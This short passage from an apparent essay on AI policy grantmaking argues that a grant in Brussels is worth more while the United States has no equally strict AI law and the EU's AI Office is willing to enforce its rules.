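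Finally, the value of each grant depends partly on what happens in the other capital. The EU's rules can affect American companies more while the United States has no equally strict law, provided that the AI Office is willing to enforce them. If Congress passed such a law, European rules could no longer raise standards in the United States, and a grant in Brussels would be worth less.
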